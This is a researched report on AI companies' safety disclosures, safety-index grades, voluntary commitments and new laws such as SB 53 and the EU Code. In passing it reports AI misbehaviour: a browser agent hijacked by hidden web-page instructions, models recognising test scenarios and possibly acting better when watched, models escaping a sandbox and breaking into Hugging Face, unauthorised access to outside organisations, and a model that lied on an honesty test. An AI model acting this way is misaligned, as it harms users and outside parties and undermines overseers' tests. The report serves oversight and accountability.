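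Readers can compare little of what the companies publish. Some developers write mostly about capability benchmarks, while others give more space to safety tests or the decision to release. Some report dozens of measured results and others only a handful. Even when two companies report the same benchmark, they may have tested their models with different reasoning times, subsets of the tasks, or tools.

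### What developers of AI agents disclose

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it can send emails, edit files and spend money. The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, covers 12 chat assistants that can use tools, 5 agents that operate a web browser or a device, and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents. This latest edition came out in February 2026 and describes the agents as they stood on 31 December 2025.

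Eight of the 45 items concerned safety, giving 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them, or 56%. The share without information was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat assistants. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with information on all eight items. Products from Moonshot AI and Manus had information on just one.

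The biggest gaps were in test results. Of the 30 agents, 25 had no published internal safety results, and 23 had no information about testing by outsiders. Only four had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Half of the agents came with a reference to a safety framework, so developers were much more willing to publish their safety principles than their test results.

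Companies that make business platforms mostly treat safety as data security and compliance. HubSpot, for example, lists SOC 2 among its credentials and reports that an outside firm tried to break into its agent builder, but it doesn't publish the method or the results. Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, worked with less human involvement than almost any other product in the index. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside testing of it, though security researchers had shown that hidden instructions on a web page could hijack it.

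Most of these companies' agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers publish system cards. Leon Staufer argues in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that these cards are not enough, because developers concentrate on the model and disclose little about the agent built on top.

Some experimental evidence supports Staufer's view. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports tests of models on their own and inside "scaffolds", the software that turns a model into an agent. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a task into pieces and combines the answers. With it, the share of safe answers on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, was between 1 and 38 percentage points lower, depending on the model. This result covers only one scaffold and one benchmark, and a 1-point drop hardly matters. But a customer can't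 know in advance how large the drop will be for a particular agent, and the underlying model's system card won't show it.

The index is based on public documents in English and Mandarin, and the researchers did not test the agents themselves, so some companies may have good results that they keep private. The entries are also nearly a year old, and the market changes monthly.

### When a published result tells readers little

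Developers choose which test results to publish, usually after they know the scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came out within a month of each other, and each company reported results for eight of the AI Index's nine capability benchmarks, so a customer can easily compare the models on at least seven of them.

A customer can't use published results to compare the safety of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI reported one result from the responsible-AI list, for StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests when the user tries to trick it. Anthropic reported three other benchmarks, none of which OpenAI reported. Both companies also publish results from their own tests, but a model that passes 95% of its developer's tests isn't necessarily safer than one that passes 90% of a different set, because the first set may be easier.

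Few developers give enough detail for anyone to repeat a test. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a database of published results for 5,816 models and checked 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure. In 96.5% of them, at least one basic setting was missing, such as the maximum length of an answer or the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. On average, the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers 0.0%. The database may lack some details that are in the original documents, but that wouldn't obviously explain why developers supplied fewer settings than outsiders.

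These settings matter because scores often change when someone else runs the test. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, though, only one party had reported a result. On its *Evaluation Cards* website, which grew out of the same project, the EvalEval Coalition asks developers to state their settings, the exact test set and the number of attempts, which would take only a few lines.

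Readers cannot compare a developer's models over time when the developer changes its tests. Anthropic used to report how its models behaved in invented scenarios that tempted them to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. According to a passage in the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic left out the full results because the model had often recognised the scenarios as tests. This is a good reason, since a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual, but readers still cannot tell whether Haiku 4.5 was more or less prone to blackmail than earlier models. Campsie and colleagues describe a similar problem with capability benchmarks, which developers replace once most models score near the maximum.

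A company can also publish a bad result where few people will notice it. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a decline in the handling of self-harm risks that Anthropic reported beneath a reassuring headline. The researchers saw comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. A table of what companies disclose would list such a result as "reported".

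Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that outsiders also cannot verify that the developer tested the same system it released, or that the published transcripts are complete.

### Why developers hold back details

The best argument for secrecy is the risk of misuse. A detailed report on a biological weapons test could show which steps an attacker finds hardest and which of them the model can help with. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Microsoft promises to publish relevant evaluations "with care taken to minimize information hazards". In the same sentence, it promises to protect commercially sensitive information, a much less public-spirited reason for withholding results. A reader who finds a gap in the published results can't tell which reason explains it.

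Developers also have a scientific reason to keep test questions private, because published questions are more likely to end up in the next model's training data. However, readers then have to trust the developer's account of the questions.

Neither argument justifies much of what is missing. A company can state how many questions it asked, who graded the answers and how many attempts the model had without revealing a single question. The misuse argument also does not apply to tests for social bias. The questions in WMDP are already public, so a score on it reveals little, yet at most two of the seven models in the AI Index had one. Some companies may prefer harder tests of their own.

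The industry has started to work out what it can safely disclose. The Frontier Model Forum has drafted reporting tiers for biological safety tests, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting the results of chemical and biological tests.

In November 2026, OpenAI published a model card with evaluation details for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) call this a rare move in a field that depends on a few opaque tools. They argue that the published error rates let child-safety teams use the tool as effectively as possible and improve on it, although one might worry that the rates would also help offenders evade detection. Outsiders could hardly produce these figures themselves, because possessing the images is a crime in most countries.

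## What grades do experts give companies' safety practices?

In July 2026, seven experts graded nine AI developers on safety and gave none of them higher than a C+. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points on a scale that runs to 4.3, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades appear in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular report card from a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Unlike the transparency index, it grades the quality of a company's practices as well as how much the company discloses.

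### How the index works

The index has 37 indicators, which the institute groups into six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks, user privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, measures, reduces and governs risks |
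| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Publishing the model's standing instructions, signing voluntary codes, stance on regulation |

The institute's researchers gathered evidence until 3 June 2026 from system cards, research papers, company policies, news reports and benchmark results. They also sent each company a 35-question survey about matters companies rarely publish, such as their financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered before.

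The researchers then laid out the evidence in grading sheets with a column for each company. Under biological and chemical risks, OpenAI's entry for GPT-5.5 lists nine evaluations and programmes, including 350 virology questions and several comparisons with PhD-level scientists. DeepSeek's entry for its V4 model reads "Not Mentioned".

Each reviewer read the sheets for the domains in their field and gave every company a letter grade in each domain. The sheets described an absolute standard for each grade, so all nine companies could have earned an A. Reviewers decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. For current harms, for example, one reviewer might rely mainly on benchmark scores while another might give more weight to lawsuits over users' suicides.

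### From letters to an overall score

The institute converts letter grades to numbers on the scale American universities use for grade averages. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3.

If four reviewers grade a company's governance B, B, C+ and C-, their grades are worth 3.0, 3.0, 2.3 and 1.7. These average 2.5, so the company gets a C+ for the domain. The institute then averages the six domain scores with equal weight, so the four indicators for existential safety together count as much as the ten for information sharing.

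Anthropic's six published letter grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55. Its official score is 2.66 because the institute averages the exact domain scores, which the letters only approximate. The published figures all fit a rule that a company gets a letter only if its score reaches that letter's full value. This explains why Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ even though it is much closer to a B-, and why xAI failed with 0.65, 0.05 short of a D-.

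### The July 2026 grades

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
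| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The widest gap between the top three and the rest is in risk assessment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all document how they test for dangerous abilities, work with outside testers and pay people who find flaws. Two reviewers thought OpenAI's tests covered the broadest range of risks, and another praised Anthropic's tests of whether a model schemes against its users or can do AI research by itself. Reviewers found little or nothing to assess at Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral.

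Reviewers also found gaps in safety testing at almost every company. According to the institute, no developer ran a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. Such a trial compares how well people manage a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Google's grading sheet lists early results from an outside laboratory trial, but the sheet draws partly on documents for an earlier model, which may be why the trial didn't count. Few companies had their safety evaluations independently checked. OpenAI disclosed that some outside testing was finished only after its own staff had been using the model widely.

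Five companies have published a safety framework, and reviewers judged Anthropic's the most detailed. The reviewers complained that the frameworks rarely give numerical thresholds and often leave it unclear who can stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and xAI names nobody with the authority to decide. Companies' retreat from pledges to pause development troubled the panel most, and it gave Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) its headline. Z.ai and Alibaba have no framework, but they still got a D- because they have safety teams and have signed general commitments that one reviewer called "generic".

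For current harms, good benchmark scores didn't always lead to a good grade. xAI got a failing grade after reports that people used Grok to make sexualised images of minors. Reviewers marked OpenAI down over a lawsuit from the family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide. They marked Google DeepMind down over its connection to Character.ai, a chatbot company facing similar claims. Meta's record on child safety includes a $375 million jury finding. Alibaba did better than reviewers expected on benchmarks and in disclosing its models' misaligned behaviour.

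Companies scored worst on existential safety, where Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade, a D+. The institute states in its key findings that no company "exceeds C-", which is true but makes the results sound better than they were. Reviewers found that even the top three companies had no explicit strategy for controlling highly capable AI, and gave them credit mainly for publishing research and supporting outside researchers. One reviewer also doubted interpretability (studying a model's internal workings), a technique developers rely on heavily, on the grounds that "detection is not prevention".

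Reviewers lowered governance grades when a company's conduct fell short of its policies. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, for example, but the company had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. Anthropic earned the best grade for information sharing, partly because it alone publishes both the standing instructions for its chatbot and a specification of how its models should behave. Reviewers also credited Anthropic with generally engaging constructively on regulation, and found OpenAI and Google DeepMind more hostile.

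### Four editions since 2024

The first edition, in November 2024, covered six companies. The institute has added one company in each edition since, so an average across all companies would mean little. Anthropic has come first with a C+ in each of the last three. The table compares the July 2026 scores with the December 2025 scores, from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), for the eight companies in both:

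| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |

The average for these eight companies fell from 1.56 to 1.39, almost entirely because of xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai. OpenAI's overall grade dropped from C+ to C, but its score fell by only 0.03, from just above the 2.3 boundary to just below it. A single reviewer could cause a change that small. If one reviewer lowered OpenAI by a full letter in one domain, its overall score would fall by 0.024 if all seven reviewers graded that domain, or by 0.042 if only four did.

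Between the two editions, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left the panel and Robert Trager joined. The institute also added two indicators to the current harms domain, on major incidents and on military use. Neither change obviously explains the half-point drops at xAI and DeepSeek, since both companies also scored lower in domains whose indicators stayed the same. But the top three companies' scores changed too little to be evidence that those companies became less safe.

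The highest-scoring companies' overall scores held steady, but their scores in particular domains changed more. Anthropic fell from a B to a C+ in risk assessment and rose in four other domains. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) had praised Anthropic for running the only trials of biological risk with human participants. A year later, reviewers listed the lack of such trials as a failing across the industry.

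Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. Reviewers credited it with a more detailed safety framework and more testing. It also answered the institute's survey, which it had not done in December. Companies get some credit for answering, which is one of the ten information-sharing indicators.

The Future of Life Institute had not published a winter 2026 edition by early December, when its home page still listed the July edition. The grades therefore do not reflect anything companies have released or promised since 3 June.

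### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, a research non-profit, rates only the safety frameworks, but in much more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. Scores on each criterion run from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. The criteria carry different weights but fall into four groups that count equally: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on the four groups, for an overall score of 34%.

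One criterion is whether a company defines its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. A company could express this as a number of deaths from a biological attack, or describe the worst scenario it would accept. All twelve companies scored below 25% on this criterion, often because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Companies also lose marks for writing that they "may" rather than "will" do something.

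Anthropic scored highest, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, a developer from the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, and xAI and Nvidia 16% each. Magic scored 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. A company that adopted the best commitment any company had made on each criterion would score 51%.

The Safety Index takes its four framework indicators from SaferAI, and for the July 2026 edition it also drew on SaferAI's evidence. This makes it possible to see how much depends on who does the marking:

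| Company | SaferAI, 2025 | Safety Index framework grade, December 2025 | Safety Index framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

In December 2025 the institute's reviewers graded Google a full letter above Meta, while SaferAI had Meta one percentage point ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta commits more explicitly to modelling how harm could happen, while Google uses more discretionary language. They suggest that other ratings put Google higher because they also count things like research and system cards. That can explain differences in overall rank, but it should matter less in a domain meant to cover only the framework. By July the two companies' framework grades were much closer.

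The standards differ as well. SaferAI gave Anthropic's May 2025 policy 34%, while the institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a C+ when that policy was in force. SaferAI compares AI companies with industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, and its researchers describe the benchmark as aspirational. Its percentages are best read as measures of how close a company comes to that ideal.

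SaferAI's method checks whether a company has made a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good, so a company could score well for setting a danger threshold that is far too high. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third, a conflict of interest that the 2025 paper discloses. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that SaferAI had scored. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so the paper's scores may no longer be its latest.

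### Objections to the grades

Because reviewers choose their own weights, two of them can agree on every fact about a company and still give it different grades. The institute argues that experts should be free to emphasise what they consider most important, but concedes that this makes the grading less consistent.

Reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military work between 2024 and 2026, and xAI and Mistral also seek defence contracts. Reviewers criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the company's system. Reviewers may have singled out Anthropic because of that report, and a company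 with less press coverage of its contracts could escape the same scrutiny. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* adds that military use alone does not show that a model is unsafe.

The institute also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, which may help reviewers to be frank about companies they deal with but conceals how far they disagree. Grades of B, B, F and F average 1.5, a D+, as do grades of C-, C-, D+ and D+. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. The institute publishes anonymous comments like these along with the evidence, so outsiders can check the facts but can't reconstruct the grades. SaferAI, by contrast, publishes a score, quotations and its reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion.

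A more basic concern is that the index's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is an advocacy group. It says it wants the index to put "reputational pressure" on companies. Low grades also support the argument of its chair, Max Tegmark, who told the journalist Nihal Krishan that the only lasting solution is "binding safety standards on everyone" (Krishan, 2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*).

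The institute's main safeguard is that outside experts do the grading. They are volunteers, and the institute says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. But the institute also writes the indicators and assembles the evidence. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company could test its models very carefully and still reject that policy.

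The institute's priorities probably affect how high the grades are more than how the companies rank. It included existential safety as a separate domain because it considers existential risks urgent, although it acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover company strategies for them. Without this domain, Anthropic's average, calculated from its letter grades, would rise from 2.55 to 2.80. The ranking would change little, because the top three companies overall are also the top three in this domain and the other six all failed it.

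The last objection is that the index rewards paperwork. The benchmark results and the record of serious incidents come closest to measuring outcomes. Most of the other indicators cover what a company tests, publishes, promises or supports, and a rich company can afford to do more of these things. When Krishan asked about the American companies at the top, Tegmark said he didn't know whether they did well because of where they are based or because they are the richest and have worked on safety the longest.

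The institute accepts much of this criticism. It says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, and that its focus on documents may undervalue factors such as safety culture. It also says benchmarks and known incidents probably understate the harm that AI causes. Given these limits, a C+ isn't good evidence that a product is safe. Failing grades are more informative in one respect, because a company that had done substantial safety work could usually improve its grade by publishing it.

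Chinese companies may have a better reason for publishing less. They make fewer voluntary commitments partly because Chinese regulators expect different things of them, such as security assessments before release. The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for this reason, and it noted in December 2025 that those rules gave Chinese firms stronger baseline accountability on some indicators. But no binding national rule in China explicitly covers the most extreme risks, so regulation doesn't make up for the missing tests of dangerous abilities.

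### Do the most transparent companies get the best safety grades?

Eight companies appear in both the July 2026 Safety Index and the 2025 transparency index. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It equals 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

To calculate it, rank the eight companies on each index, leaving out those that appear in only one. Then take the difference between each company's two ranks, called d, and square it:

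| Company | Transparency score | Rank | Safety score | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | 2 | 2.01 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 2.28 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 0.47 | 7 | −3 | 9 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 1.32 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | 0.87 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral | 18 | 7 | 0.33 | 8 | −1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 8 | 0.65 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

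The squared differences add up to 18. With n companies and no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

For eight companies this gives 1 − (6 × 18) / (8 × 63), which is 1 − 108/504, or 0.79.

That is a strong correlation. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would occur only about 3% of the time. But most of the agreement comes from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI taking the top three places on both lists. Among the other five companies, the correlation is only 0.2, so the comparison provides very little information about their order.

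Agreement between the two indexes also can't show that openness makes companies safer. The Safety Index relies mostly on public evidence, so a company that publishes more gives reviewers more to credit, and the two indexes would partly agree even if openness had no effect on safety.

The indexes also cover different periods. The transparency scores cover companies' flagship models as of May 2025, a year before the institute stopped collecting evidence for its July 2026 edition. The December 2025 Safety Index is closer in time but doesn't include Mistral. For the other seven companies, the safety grades match the transparency ranking about as closely in either edition, with a correlation of 0.71 in December and 0.75 in July. But the company whose two rankings differ most depends on the edition. In December it was xAI, which ranked last of the seven for transparency and fourth for safety.

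With the July grades, the two rankings differ most on DeepSeek, which is fourth for transparency and seventh for safety. Without DeepSeek, the correlation would be 0.93. Part of the gap is due to close scores, as DeepSeek beat Meta by only one point on transparency. With two more points, Meta would have overtaken DeepSeek, and the correlation would have been 0.86.

The rest of the gap exists because the two indexes reward different things. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, which helps its transparency score. The Safety Index gives no credit for this and may penalise it. One of its indicators measures whether a company stops people from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, which is very hard once the weights are public. In December 2025 the institute's reviewers advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights. DeepSeek also has no published safety framework or whistleblowing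 policy, and its models did badly on safety benchmarks.

DeepSeek's safety grades also fell after the transparency researchers scored it. In December 2025 the reviewers gave DeepSeek a C- for information sharing and Meta a D-. The transparency index had also ranked DeepSeek above Meta. By July 2026 DeepSeek had dropped to a D- and Meta had risen to a D+.

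## Do companies keep the safety commitments they publish?

Sixteen technology companies made safety commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. By the end of 2024, researchers could find public evidence for only about half of what the companies had promised, though the companies may have done some of the rest privately. Since January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to follow their own safety frameworks.

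### How to audit a promise

An auditor starts by breaking a company's promise into checkable statements. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI said it would "continue to publish our Preparedness findings with each frontier model release". Preparedness is the company's name for its work on severe risks. The auditor would have to decide which releases count as frontier models, which findings OpenAI has to publish for each one, and whether "with" means on the same day. The auditor then collects dated evidence and marks each statement as kept, broken or unverifiable.

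OpenAI clearly kept its promise with GPT-6 Astra. It published its *Safety overview* (2026) and a full system card on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model.

xAI broke one. It had agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but all it had by then was a draft made up largely of placeholders. The fuller version came six months late, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies and has accused several companies of breaking them.

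Outsiders usually can't verify a company's promise to limit which employees can access a model's weights, because only the company has the access logs.

### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic check so far. Seven companies signed the eight commitments in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find flaws, to protect unreleased weights, to reward people who report vulnerabilities, and to label AI-made images and audio.

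Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. One indicator is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team. To pass, a company had to identify such a team and document that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act, and only Google and Inflection did.

Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6%, a lower rate than in the 2025 transparency index. The team attributes much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

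The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13%. IBM scored 53% but later came far ahead of OpenAI in the transparency index. The two assessments cover different disclosures. OpenAI could earn points from Wang and colleagues for its bug bounties and its testing agreement with the US government without revealing anything about its training data.

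The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Their average score for this commitment is 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in the body, but only the lower figure is possible. Eleven companies scored zero, and none of the other five passed more than two of the three indicators, so all sixteen together scored at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 21%. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was also low, at 34%. Every company scored zero on the indicator for supporting initiatives that help citizens understand AI.

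A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because the scoring has no separate mark for "unverifiable" and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. But for each of the three security indicators, at least one company passed, so the others could probably have said more without helping thieves.

Some points were too easy to earn. The average for labelling AI-made content was 92%, largely because companies that made no image or audio models passed automatically. The researchers also credited any constructive step, whatever else the company was doing. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, even though, as Wang and colleagues note, encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The true share of promises kept could therefore be higher or lower than 53%.

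### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework that set out which risks it would consider intolerable. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. The details were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

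The best current count comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that twelve of the twenty companies have published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not done so by late 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are partial cases. IBM had summarised its existing rules for governing AI, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The July 2026 AI Safety Index still found no framework at Mistral or Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

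Holding back a model that crosses a company's own limits is harder than publishing a framework, and nobody has systematically checked whether the twelve companies kept their promise to do so. The evidence consists of individual cases, many raised by the Midas Project.

In August 2025 xAI published a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher writes that the company released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is a bigger danger when it works as an agent, as coding models do. A company can reasonably limit a rule to certain kinds of model, but it should write that into the rule before releasing a model that fails the test.

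### Late and missing system cards

Companies also promise to test new models and to publish the results, and they can keep one promise while breaking the other. In its framework, Google commits to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

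The Midas Project asked Google where the new safety results were. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied, and later said that Google had run further tests confirming the update was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on 3.1 Pro since the update, which would mean users had the new model for seven days before Google published its card. Google has not confirmed this, and even if it is true, Google may have run the tests on time and only published the results late.

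xAI's gap was much longer, as it released models for years before publishing its first extensive card.

### What California's SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. The central duty is to publish a safety framework explaining how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks (Fortune, 2026). These are risks of incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

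A company must then follow the framework it has published, and must not make misleading statements about its compliance. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the model's release. The state can therefore enforce promises that used to be voluntary, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Gallagher points out that this is very little for a company like OpenAI, which investors valued at $730 billion.

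Under the law, no official or auditor regularly checks that a company is doing what its framework requires. A breach will probably become known only if the company admits it, an employee reports it, or an outsider notices a contradiction in the company's documents.

Companies must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law did not require OpenAI to report this. The law covers incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test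 OpenAI was running. OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway, after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it called for the bill to go further. One expert told Fortune that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

A company can also choose which of its promises the law will enforce. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and left its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The compliance framework defines levels of risk but doesn't tie them to binding safeguards.

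### The EU Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice covers models that pose "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses this risk. Companies that sign the chapter agree to write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, test their models against that limit and report serious incidents. They also send the EU's AI Office their framework and a report on each model, so the regulator receives material that the public may never see. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only this chapter. Companies that don't sign still have to comply with the AI Act.

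The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. These powers go well beyond California's, but the Office doesn't have to use them on every model.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both received requests, which concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the Office had judged them insufficient.

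Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, calls this an investigation, but a request for information is an early step. Constantin adds that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. By early December 2026, the AI Office had not announced a finding or a fine against either company.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of SB 53 was a dispute over one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework sets two danger levels, High and Critical, for each kind of risk. A model is High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. One column of the table lists the risks that such a model poses, and another lists the safeguards that OpenAI requires.

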